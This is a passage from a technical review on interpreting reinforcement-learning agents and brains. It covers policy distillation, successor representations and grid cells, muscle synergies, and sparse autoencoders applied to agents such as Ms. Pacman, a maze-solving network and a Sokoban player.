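|---|---|---|
| Network: −tanh(x) | −1.05 | −13.5 |
| Two terms: −0.98x + 0.23x³ | −1.06 | Falls without limit |
| One term: −0.84x | −1.02 | −9.2 |

The two-term equation closely matches the network within the recorded range. At x = 3, however, its cubic term outweighs the other term, so the equation pushes the cart away from the centre, while the network would push it back. Neither the recorded data nor the return from x = 1 reveals this problem.

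The one-term equation does better than the network from both starting points, but it is a worse description of the network because at x = 3 it pushes about two and a half times as hard. A researcher who judged copies by return alone would prefer this equation and would then be wrong about how hard the network pushes a cart far from the centre.

### What a readable copy leaves out

A policy in named terms is easier to read than a latent code, but its size still matters. A decision tree with up to ten yes-or-no questions per decision can have 1,024 leaves. Anyone can trace a single decision through ten comparisons and may still have no idea what the policy does in general. The test of readability is whether people can predict the policy's action in a new situation. Counting leaves or terms is easier than testing people, but it is only a substitute. A single latent number fails this test, since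 nobody can predict an action from the code 0.37 without running the decoder.

People can understand a readable copy perfectly and still be wrong about the original. In the grid, suppose the network goes up to the top edge and then right, while the copy goes right first and then up. Both have an average return of 0.66, but they choose the same action in only eight of 24 cells. If someone blocks a cell in the middle of the top edge, the network gets stuck on its way from the lower left corner but the copy doesn't, so an operator who relied on the copy would not predict the failure.

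How much this matters depends on what the copy is for. If an engineer replaces the network with the tree or equation, the copy's rules are the actual reasons for every action, and the only possible loss is in performance. If the network stays in control, the copy is a hypothesis about the network's behaviour, supported only in the states where someone has compared the two.

A copy also doesn't show how the network arrives at its actions, because the method uses only the actions. Finding that out requires looking at the network's activations.

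## Do brains use such bases for value and action?

Animals also learn policies and values. When a rat or mouse explores a room, each place cell in its hippocampus fires in one or a few spots, while each grid cell in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fires in many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposed that place cells encode the successor representation and grid cells encode its eigenvectors. If so, grid cells encode something close to Mahadevan's proto-value functions.

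### Place cells as predictions

Under this proposal, each place cell represents one state and fires in proportion to the expected discounted number of future visits to that state. Its firing field, the map of where it fires and how strongly, is then a column of the successor representation. That column is also the value function for a reward of 1 in the cell's state. To compute the value of the animal's current state, another brain area would only need to multiply each cell's firing by the reward in that cell's state and sum the products.

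For an animal that wanders at random in an open room, the predictive account gives round fields that fade with distance, much like the traditional account in which place cells signal the current location. The two accounts differ when there is a wall. Spots on either side of it may be centimetres apart but a long walk from each other, so a predictive field should stop at the wall. Recorded fields do become distorted around barriers. When experimenters blocked a path in a maze, the fields near the block changed much more than distant ones. The simulated fields did the same, because discounting limits the effect of distant changes.

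The effect of walls doesn't settle the question, because walls would also affect a cell whose firing depended on walking distance. One-way travel is a better test. A predictive cell should fire more just before its state than just past it, like the clockwise agent's values in the six-state ring. In rats that run repeatedly in one direction along a track, place fields do stretch against the direction of travel. Stachenfeld and colleagues' predictive model reproduces this skew qualitatively, and neither of the distance-based models they compared it with can.

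The theory explains the effects of reward less well. In one experiment, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to find a hidden platform. More place fields were centred in the platform's segment than in any other, and the segment before it had the second most. The simulation produces higher firing near the platform and a backward skew, which could explain both findings. But it also predicts larger fields near the platform, whereas the recorded fields were about the same size everywhere.

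Some evidence also comes from outside navigation. When people watched sequences of images drawn from a random walk on a graph, images with similar successors produced similar activity in the hippocampus. This fits the theory, but brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, so they can't show what individual cells encode.

It is also unclear what the brain uses as states and where it represents the predictions. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, replaced the grid of states with simulated boundary vector cells, which respond to walls at a preferred distance and direction. Their model accounted well for how place and grid cells respond to stretched rooms and new barriers. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* instead treats place cells as the inputs to the prediction. The resulting fields extend along walls and into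 corners, and resemble those of neurons in the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus.

### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Eigenvectors depend on how an environment's states connect, so the proposal predicts that grid patterns change with the shape of the room. The table compares recordings with the eigenvectors, drawing on Stachenfeld and colleagues and on a review by Dorrell and Whittington (2026), *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

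| Situation | Recorded grid cells | Successor eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Square room | Lattices line up with the walls | Same |
| Circular room | Orientation varies more | Same |
| Trapezoidal room | Pattern differs between the two halves | Same |
| Hairpin maze | Fields repeat in alternate arms | Same |
| Rectangular room | About equal spacing in all directions | Spacing can differ between the two axes |
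| Cells with the same lattice | Thousands, each shifted differently | Two |
| Directed movement | Lattices stay fairly hexagonal | Clean grids need random movement |

The "two" comes from pairs like those in the ring. Each eigenfunction is a shifted copy of its partner, and any further shifted copy would be a mixture of the two. Also, many of the eigenvectors in a room are stripes or irregular blobs, not lattices.

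Stachenfeld and colleagues also simulated two connected rooms. In earlier recordings from such an enclosure, grid cells at first repeated the same pattern in each room, then over several days developed a single pattern across both. The eigenvectors changed in the same way, but only the final pattern tests the theory, because the initial repetition followed from the simulation's assumption that the animal did not yet know how the rooms fit together.

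The matches in oddly shaped rooms have another possible explanation. Dorrell and Whittington point out that an animal may correct its sense of position when it meets a wall. A lattice that is regular in the animal's own coordinates would then look bent on the experimenter's map, even if the brain used no eigenvectors of the room.

### Why non-negative patterns become hexagonal

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) fed the activity of 625 simulated place cells into a network that learns principal components, which are closely related to successor eigenvectors. The output formed square-like patterns when the weights were unrestricted, but hexagonal ones when the weights had to be non-negative. Over about 1,500 simulations, this restriction raised the average score for hexagonal symmetry from 0.30 to 1.07. The restriction is biologically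 reasonable, since most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory.

A short calculation shows why a hexagonal pattern is best. Suppose the pattern is a sum of waves of a single wavelength, set by the inputs, each with height 1, plus a constant that raises the pattern's lowest point to zero. The constant contains no information about position, so the best pattern is the one in which the waves account for the largest share of the sum of squares.

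| Pattern | Waves | Lowest point before lifting | Share in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | −1 | 33% |
| Squares | 2, at right angles | −2 | 20% |
| Hexagons | 3, at 60° to one another | −1.5 | 40% |

For hexagons, the waves contribute 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the constant contributes 1.5² = 2.25, so the waves' share is 1.5/3.75, or 40%. Although three waves at 60° can all peak at the same point, they can't all reach their minimum together, so hexagons need a smaller constant than squares do.

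The calculation assumes that a constant pattern captures none of the input activity. But ordinary place fields are positive everywhere, so a constant pattern captures much of their activity, and it is already non-negative. Dordek and colleagues got no hexagons from plain bell-shaped fields until they made the inputs average zero, for example by surrounding each field with a ring of inhibition.

Dorrell and Whittington object that recorded place cells fit plain bell shapes better than fields with such a ring. The non-negative patterns also fall into two groups with orientations 30° apart, while real grid cells form modules whose members share a spacing and orientation. Non-negativity therefore explains the shape of a single cell's pattern better than the way patterns are organized across the population.

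### An artificial agent with this basis

An agent might benefit from the basis that grid cells inspired, whatever grid cells themselves do. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) computed the eigenvectors of a random walk over state-action pairs. Their agent fits a weighted sum of these eigenvectors to the immediate reward, then multiplies each weight by its eigenvector's gain to obtain the random walk's Q-values without learning any long-term predictions.

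The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. This policy isn't always optimal, but it always reaches the goal if moves are deterministic and a single goal gives the only reward. A state's value under the random walk is an average of its actions' Q values, so the highest Q is at least as large as the state's value. Unless the chosen action reaches the goal, the next state's value must therefore be at least 1/γ times the current state's, and values can't keep growing at that rate forever.

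The agent had to navigate a walled maze with 84 cells, where the goal switched between two locations every 250,000 steps. One version used a basis computed beforehand from a million random steps, and another built its basis from its own transitions. Both stayed near the maximum return after each switch. DQN and SimpleSF, which learns successor features with a neural network, lost most of their return each time.

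The comparison was uneven, as Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. DQN and SimpleSF had to learn the maze from images, while one of the new agents started with a complete description of the maze's transitions and the other received the identity of its current cell. The version with the precomputed basis also used 128 functions for 336 state-action pairs, which is only moderate compression.

The experiment involves no neural data and no hexagonal patterns, so it is evidence that the basis is useful, but not that brains use it. A basis that reflected how often the agent had made each transition also did worse than one built from a uniform random walk. This fits poorly with the recordings from rats, where skewed place fields reflect the animals' actual habits.

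### Tracking one's own movement

The main rival account is that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. This explains why the cells in a module have shifted copies of the same lattice. When the animal steps north, activity should pass from one cell to the cell whose lattice is shifted north by that step, and this rule holds everywhere in the room. Cells with irregular fields would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. A module is wasteful as a pure code for position, because each of its cells fires the same way at two spots one lattice spacing apart.

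The circuit evidence is good. Some entorhinal cells fire on the lattice only when the animal heads in a particular direction, and models of path integration require such cells to shift the activity. Dorrell and Whittington report that estimated connections between these cells and ordinary grid cells match the shifted pattern the models require. Mice lacking a type of glutamate receptor in the surrounding region had disrupted grid cells but intact firing in other spatial cells, and they were worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington have developed theories of path integration, but these recordings and interventions don't depend on their models.

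The two accounts are compatible in principle, since the brain could use grid cells both to track movement and as a basis for values. They also predict similar patterns in an open room, because path integration that uses the same rule at every location requires a code built from a few waves, and the Laplacian eigenfunctions of an open room are also waves. Hexagonal firing in an open room is therefore poor evidence for a value basis.

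### Resemblance in trained networks

Artificial networks seemed like a way to find out which task produces grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that recurrent networks develop hexagonal grids when they learn path integration with non-negative firing rates.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete then trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit with a high grid score. Networks that had to output coordinates or plain bell-shaped place fields formed no lattices. Lattices appeared mainly when the target place fields had a particular kind of inhibitory surround, and the width the programmer chose for those fields set the grid's spacing.

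*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) disputes the analysis and simulations behind this criticism. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) maintains that the networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately. Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings rules out these models, because the brain could have the right settings, but they consider the unrealistic place fields a serious problem. They also describe later models that produce several modules by combining path integration with other objectives.

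A more serious problem for interpreting units by their appearance is that some of these networks can path-integrate without their grid-like units. Units with stripe-shaped fields track position.

Place-like units are even less diagnostic, because many objectives produce them. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units to reconstruct shuffled images from virtual environments. When a penalty discouraged units from being active together, most developed one or two place fields. Without the penalty, many fired almost everywhere, although position was equally easy to read from the whole population. Other groups have obtained place-like units by training networks to predict their inputs or to keep their activity stable over time.

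So the existence of place fields is weak evidence for successor representations. The backward skew is stronger evidence, because shuffled images contain no direction of travel that could produce it. Place-like codes also don't guarantee better learning. Agents with the sparse autoencoders did better than agents with ordinary ones on one of four tasks, about the same on another, and apparently worse on two.

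### Muscle synergies

Moving a limb requires an activation level for each of many muscles. According to the muscle synergy hypothesis, the nervous system simplifies this by activating muscles in fixed combinations. If m(t) lists the muscles' activity at time t, then

m(t) ≈ c₁(t)w₁ + … + cₖ(t)wₖ

Each synergy w gives the proportions in which it activates the muscles, and c(t) gives its strength at time t. Researchers usually find the synergies by applying non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to electrical recordings from the muscles, so the synergies describe actions directly, without a value function.

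In *A Limited Set of Muscle Synergies for Force Control During a Postural Task*, Ting and Macpherson (2005) recorded hindlimb muscle activity in cats while the platform under them moved in different directions. Four muscle synergies accounted for more than 95% of the variability in this activity, and each was associated with a force against the ground in a particular direction.

A good fit with four parts need not mean that the nervous system uses four parts. Suppose an elbow has three muscles that bend it and two that straighten it, each with an independent reflex that resists stretching. Straightening the elbow stretches the three bending muscles in proportions set by their attachments, and bending it stretches the other two. If each muscle's activity is proportional to its stretch, NMF perfectly reconstructs the activity of all five muscles from two synergies, even though no neural signal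 links the muscles.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012) made this argument in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies of Neural Origin*, using cadaver experiments and computer models. They showed that a limb's joints restrict changes in muscle length to a few dimensions, so independent reflexes can produce apparent synergies. Tasks that require only certain forces can also reduce the number of dimensions.

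*Differences in Adaptation Rates after Virtual Surgeries Provide Direct Evidence for Modularity* (Berger et al., 2013) offers a reply. People moved a cursor by tensing their arm muscles, and the researchers then changed how each muscle moved the cursor, as if a surgeon had reattached the tendons. People adapted faster when they could still reach every target by recombining their existing synergies than when they needed new muscle combinations. The anatomy of the real arm can't easily explain this difference, because the simulated tendons determined how the cursor moved. The result doesn't show whether the synergies are built into the nervous system or are habits, but it is much better evidence for them than the share of variance they explain.

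### Value and salience in dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons respond to rewards and to events that predict them, but also to events that are merely striking. One neuron's burst can therefore mix value with salience, the degree to which an event stands out. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a sparse coding method for separating them called Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning, or DUNL. It models a neuron's average firing rate as

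rate(t) = baseline + Σₖ Σₑ aₖₑ hₖ(t − tₑ)

The kernel hₖ is the typical time course of one kind of response, tₑ is the time of event e, and aₖₑ is the strength of response k to that event. The codes are sparse because responses begin at only a few moments. DUNL turns the steps of a sparse coding algorithm into the layers of a neural network, so a researcher can inspect the kernels and amplitudes in the trained network.

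For example, suppose a salience response adds 4, 2 and 0 spikes in three successive time bins, and a value response adds 0, 1 and 3. An event with salience 2 and no value adds 12 spikes in total (8, 4 and 0), while an event with salience 1 and value 1 adds 10 (4, 3 and 3). The event with no value would seem better from the totals alone, but the method can recover each event's salience and value exactly from the counts in each bin.

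The dopamine recordings came from mice that received rewards of different sizes, some after an odour cue and some unexpectedly. DUNL split the responses of single neurons on single trials into salience and value components. Tolooshams and colleagues found that the value component tracked reward size better than a spike count in a fixed time window. Ba notes that a person usually has to label the components, and asks whether they are the true ones. Even if they are, they describe two signals that overlap in time within a neuron, not basis functions from which the brain builds a value function over states.

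### How this compares with early vision

Olshausen and Field derived their parts from photographs, so the neural data provided an independent check. Muscle synergies and DUNL components come from biological recordings, so fitting those recordings well doesn't independently confirm them. The virtual surgeries provide independent support for synergies. DUNL would need a comparable test, such as varying an event's salience while holding its value constant and seeing whether only one component changes.

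The predictive map follows the logic of the vision result more closely, because it derives patterns from an environment and an animal's behaviour and then compares them with cells. It successfully accounts for the backward skew of place fields and their local changes in detour mazes. These successes are roughly comparable to sparse coding's predictions for animals reared under abnormal visual conditions, though less extensive. The case for grid cells as eigenvectors is considerably weaker, because researchers added non-negativity and special inputs when they already knew the pattern should be hexagonal, and because path integration explains the grid modules better.

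Place cells also aren't evidence for sparse coding of values, since the successor representation comes from predicting visits, not from a search for a few reusable parts. None of these studies has learned a sparse dictionary from the value functions or policies of many natural tasks and then found its parts in neurons, which would be the true counterpart of the vision result.

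## How are sparse features extracted from a trained agent?

Unlike neuroscientists, who can record only a small share of an animal's neurons, researchers studying an artificial agent can record every neuron in every state, change any activation, and run the same state again. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of what each neuron does explains little. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to solve this problem by applying sparse coding to a network's activations. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, early versions worked directly on images and found features such as edges, much as Olshausen and Field had.

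### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for neurons with mixed responses is superposition, in which a network gives each feature its own direction in activation space and uses more directions than it has neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls this a hypothesised mechanism. DuPlessie (2026) notes in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* that researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy models but only conjecture it in many large ones.

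Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose they store three features, each as a direction of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the inner product of any two is −0.5. Feature 1 raises the first neuron's activation, and features 2 and 3 both lower it, so the active features can't be identified from that neuron alone. Because the directions overlap, features also interfere with one another when they are active together. This interference matters little if each feature is rarely active, so superposition should be most common for sparse features.

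### From rollouts to features

An SAE analysis of an agent has six steps.

1. **Record.** The trained agent acts in its environment, and the researcher saves the activations x of one layer at every time step.
2. **Encode.** The SAE computes z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table E has one row for each feature, and there are usually several times as many features as neurons.
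3. **Limit activity.** Either training penalises the sum of the activations in z, or the SAE keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero.
4. **Decode.** The SAE rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Dz + b. The columns of D are the feature directions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖², plus λ Σ zᵢ if there is a penalty.
5. **Inspect.** The researcher collects the states in which a feature is most active and looks for what they have in common.
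6. **Steer.** The researcher changes one feature from zⱼ to a chosen value v by replacing x with x + (v − zⱼ)dⱼ, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the agent's actions.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on 500 rollouts of a robot policy. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, 64 of which are active at a time.

The first four steps use no labels, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known. In step 5, a person labels each feature based on the states it correlates with. Only step 6 tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on the feature. Its formula adds only the difference (v − zⱼ), so it keeps the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Features with clear labels can still be poor tools for steering, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) points out that their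 usefulness for steering language models varies widely.

### What the encoder gets wrong

Ordinary sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each example. An SAE computes coefficients in a single pass, which is much faster but less accurate. In the two-neuron example, if the SAE has the correct directions, uses the transpose of D as its encoder, and has b and c set to zero, each feature's activation is the inner product of x with its direction, or zero if that product is negative.

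| True sizes of features 1, 2, 3 | Activations of the two neurons | Sizes from the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoder recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features of size 1 are active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When one feature is twice as large as the other, the smaller one reads as 0, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it was absent.

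Changing the encoder weights doesn't solve the problem. The three directions sum to zero, so if a row of the encoder has a dot product of 1 with d₁, its dot products with d₂ and d₃ must sum to −1. The row therefore has to respond to at least one of features 2 and 3. A search over coefficients would recover the second and third rows of the table, apart from the effect of the penalty. No method could recover the last row, because three equal features produce the same activations as no features.

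### Penalties, top-k and dead features

As in ordinary sparse coding, the penalty on activity also makes features look weaker than they are. Keeping only the k largest activations avoids this shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. But every state then gets the same number, so an empty corridor in a video game needs as many features as a corridor full of enemies.

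*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists three further variants. BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch of examples, so complicated states can use more features than simple ones. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A gated SAE uses one pathway to select the active features and another to compute their sizes.

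Training can also leave an SAE with dead features, which never activate. The reconstruction doesn't depend on a dead feature's weights, so ordinary training can't revive the feature. Researchers can give dead features new weights, or add an auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active features missed.

### Choices that matter for agents

Language-model researchers usually train SAEs on a large body of text, but an agent produces its own data by acting. The SAE's dictionary can only separate features that vary independently in that data. Suppose an agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In recordings from those mazes, heading for the cheese is nearly the same as heading for the corner, so a dictionary is unlikely to separate them. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs recordings from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

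Recordings of the agent's own play contain the states it normally encounters. Adding random actions makes the recordings more varied but also introduces states the agent would never reach. As a compromise, DuPlessie removed the random actions used in training but kept a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action.

Successive time steps are also nearly identical. A million frames from a few hundred games contain far less information than a million independent pictures, and a rare event may occur in only a handful of games. If a researcher splits the frames at random into training and test sets, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the training set. Holding out whole episodes is safer.

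The choice of layer determines which features one can find and how easy they are to interpret. Early layers tend to represent the input, while late layers tend to represent the action. One can use probes to choose a layer. For example, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses layers of chess and Othello models where probes accurately predict properties of the board.

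For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, the researcher also has to choose what counts as one example for the SAE. A layer with 32 channels on a 10-by-10 grid has 3,200 activations. The SAE can take all of them as one example, or treat each square as a separate example with 32 activations. With separate squares, it has to learn "a wall is here" only once, and the researcher can draw each feature as a map. However, a quantity that depends on the whole grid may not be readable from any one square. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in an agent that plays this puzzle game, probes on the whole grid explained 97.7–99.7% of the variance in the agent's value estimate, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares explained only 41.0–79.2%.

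Many agents have one network with two branches at the end, one for the policy and one for the value. A feature in the shared layers may matter to only one of them. The last layer of a Q-network serves both purposes, but simple arithmetic separates them. Removing feature j changes the Q-value of action a by

−zⱼ (wₐ · dⱼ)

where wₐ holds the output weights for that action. If the change is the same for every action, the feature affects the expected return but none of the agent's choices. Only differences between the actions can change what the agent does.

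The last choice is whether to train the SAE on actions as well. A feature that matters for behaviour may account for very little of the variance in the activations, so an SAE that only reconstructs may leave it out. In their work on the Game of Hidden Rules, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ zᵢ + α ‖Gz − ℓ‖²

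Here ℓ holds the policy's scores for its possible actions, G is a linear map that predicts these scores from the features, and α = 0.1. This resembles the value term that Le and colleagues added to sparse coding. Because it builds a connection to actions into the features, finding such a connection afterwards is weaker evidence about the network.

### Ms. Pacman and the dead features

DuPlessie trained 24 Q-networks of the same design to play Ms. Pacman on the Atari 2600. Each had fewer than 880,000 parameters and trained for 20,000 games, and their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. DuPlessie then recorded the activations of each network's last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons, over another 20,000 games, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2,048 features and k = 50 on these activations.

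Many of the features were interpretable, though a large minority were not. Feature 748 of one SAE was active in about 8% of frames, most strongly when the player was leaving the bottom right corner with a power-up. Removing it raised the Q-values for moving down or right, back towards an area with few points left. Feature 63 was active in 0.56% of frames, but in two different situations. The player was either heading for a power-up in the top right corner or close to a ghost it could eat.

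DuPlessie finds it puzzling that one feature covered two situations when between 70% and 85% of the 2,048 features were unused, or "dead". The most likely reason a dead feature didn't take over the second situation is that dead features receive no training signal.

Dead features also make the live ones active more often on average. If 80% are dead, the 50 active features in each frame come from about 410, so the average live feature is active in 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers features active in more than roughly 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many live features are active much less often than average, so others must be active more often.

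Seventeen of the 24 SAEs had fewer live features than neurons. An SAE that reconstructs 512 neurons well from fewer than 512 features gives no evidence of superposition in that layer. Individual neurons may still be hard to interpret, because features needn't correspond to single neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

DuPlessie's main finding is that the networks with the best scores tended to have a moderate number of live features, while the worst had very few or very many. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points explained 33% of the variation in scores (p = 0.015). DuPlessie suggests that good networks may share a "true" number of features for the game.

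The number of live features may partly reflect the variety of the recordings rather than the contents of the network. Each SAE learned from its own network's games, and a network that loses its lives early sees different frames from one that clears most of the maze. Running all 24 networks on the same frames would help distinguish these explanations. With only 24 networks and two-thirds of the variation unexplained, the count is a poor guide to the quality of any one agent.

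In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, an earlier study of a single network, DuPlessie describes a feature that is active when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen and favours continuing or turning up over turning back. Another feature is active only when the player is losing its last life, when the game ignores the joystick. A Q-network learns to predict future reward, which drops to zero at that moment, so recognising this moment reduces the training error even though it can't improve the score. DuPlessie, however, takes the feature as a concept that the network learned without any benefit.

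These features come from the last hidden layer, so the output weights directly determine how each feature affects each Q-value. Calculating these effects shows how a feature changes the ranking of moves in a given frame, but not how the agent would play a whole game without it.

### Two hidden rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts objects into four buckets, and its only feedback is whether the game accepts each move. Tan and colleagues used two rules, each assigning four shapes to four different buckets. No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so one rejected move is enough to identify the rule. Each game starts with nine objects, and an ideal agent makes a mistake in half of its games, or about 0.056 mistakes per object.

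The agent is a small transformer that takes as input the board and up to eight earlier moves with their outcomes. It usually tries one rule first and switches if the game rejects the move. Tan and colleagues froze the agent, recorded its activations as it chose moves, and looked for features that match the shape or bucket in each move.

They first selected features with a precision of at least 80%, meaning that the shape or bucket was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. They then measured the precision of each selected group as a whole and its recall, the share of decisions with that shape or bucket in which at least one selected feature was active.

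| Concept | Recall | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

Group precision can be much lower than 80% because the features are active on the same correct decisions but on different wrong ones. For example, if four features are all active on the same 80 correct decisions and each is also active on 20 wrong ones of its own, each feature has 80% precision but the group has only 50%. The perfect recall is also less impressive than it sounds. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, a bucket group with 51.3% precision and full recall would be active in about half of all decisions, including nearly a third of those where the agent chose another bucket.

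The large dictionary also makes high recall easier. It has more than 8,700 features for activations of 256 numbers, and a feature that is active on only one correct decision has a precision of 100%. Enough such features can cover a concept even if none of them represents it. The action term in the loss may also have helped, especially for buckets, which are part of the action.

Individual features are more convincing. One is active at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time because it is right under only one of the rules. Another is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2, a move that is right under the other rule and consistently succeeds. The features distinguish a first guess from a move made once the rule is clear. But Tan and colleagues did not steer any of them, so their evidence is correlational. One test would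 be to turn off the first-guess feature and see whether the agent starts with the other rule.

### Memory in a few parameters

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, reports that the agent stores memories in sparse representations and relies on small subnetworks to act on them. A subnetwork with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full performance on the task.

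Sobotka also used these subnetworks to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%. Unlike the evidence from the Game of Hidden Rules, this evidence is causal, but each subnetwork is a selection of parameters rather than a dictionary of features, and even a tiny one can be hard to understand.

Sobotka also found that undertrained versions of the agent performed better when a mask switched off every parameter outside the selections. Choosing which parameters to keep can therefore add skill that the full network did not show. A small subnetwork that performs well proves that so few parameters are enough, but not necessarily that the full agent was using only those.

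### A maze agent without a dictionary

The cheese-seeking agent described above is a real convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map. By looking at the maps, they found 11 channels that track the cheese's location.

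They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from another maze and checked whether the agent's most probable action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location.

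Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and walk towards the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

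They also steered the agent with differences between activations. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

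This asymmetry affects how the cheese vector should be labeled. If the vector represented how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction. More plausibly, it represents the presence of cheese at a certain place, and adding a second copy doesn't change that. Consistent with this, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

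A researcher who looks for channels by eye could reach opposite conclusions about whether a network represents its goal, depending on the layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a network from the same set of maze agents and saw walls, paths and corners in the first layer. In the next layer they examined, they saw maps that respond near the mouse, which marks the agent's position, but none that respond only at the cheese.

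### When one channel serves several goals

An agent with several goals may not have a separate channel for each. In Heist, a game from the same Procgen collection as the maze, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. A network with five convolutional layers learned the game almost perfectly. In a simple test maze, the same channels responded to all four objects but at different levels, so the size of the activation carried information about the target.

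Shifting every activation in a layer by the same amount could change the agent's target. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the unmodified agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. With 4.8 added to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer, it went to the green key in 94%. With 5.8 subtracted, it went to the red key in 52%.

The maps suggest that strongly negative activations mark areas the agent still has to visit. These activations move towards zero as the agent collects the objects there. Adding a constant makes the maps look like those from later in the game, when the next target is a different key. Setting the activations in three arms of the maze to zero sent the agent into the fourth arm every time, even though the other three were open.

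SAEs with four times as many features as channels did not produce a separate feature for each key. They reconstructed the layers so well that the agent kept about 100% of its performance, but their features showed the same pattern as the original channels. Steering a single feature could send the agent to different objects, depending on the value it was set to. Most of these values were far outside the normal range, so steering is weaker evidence about normal play than setting activations to zero.

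In an SAE, the direction is usually interpreted as representing what is present, and the size as representing how strongly. This interpretation doesn't fit well if a network uses different sizes of the same direction for different things, because an SAE can reconstruct the activations well without separating those things. The researcher can still find the pattern without a dictionary by plotting activations over a whole episode.

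### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied an agent with 1.29 million parameters. It is a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one time step to the next. They trained probes to predict the agent's future moves, then changed the activations to see whether its actions changed to match. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. In the best-case column, an intervention is successful if it can produce at least one alternative move that doesn't lead to an obvious dead end.

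| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
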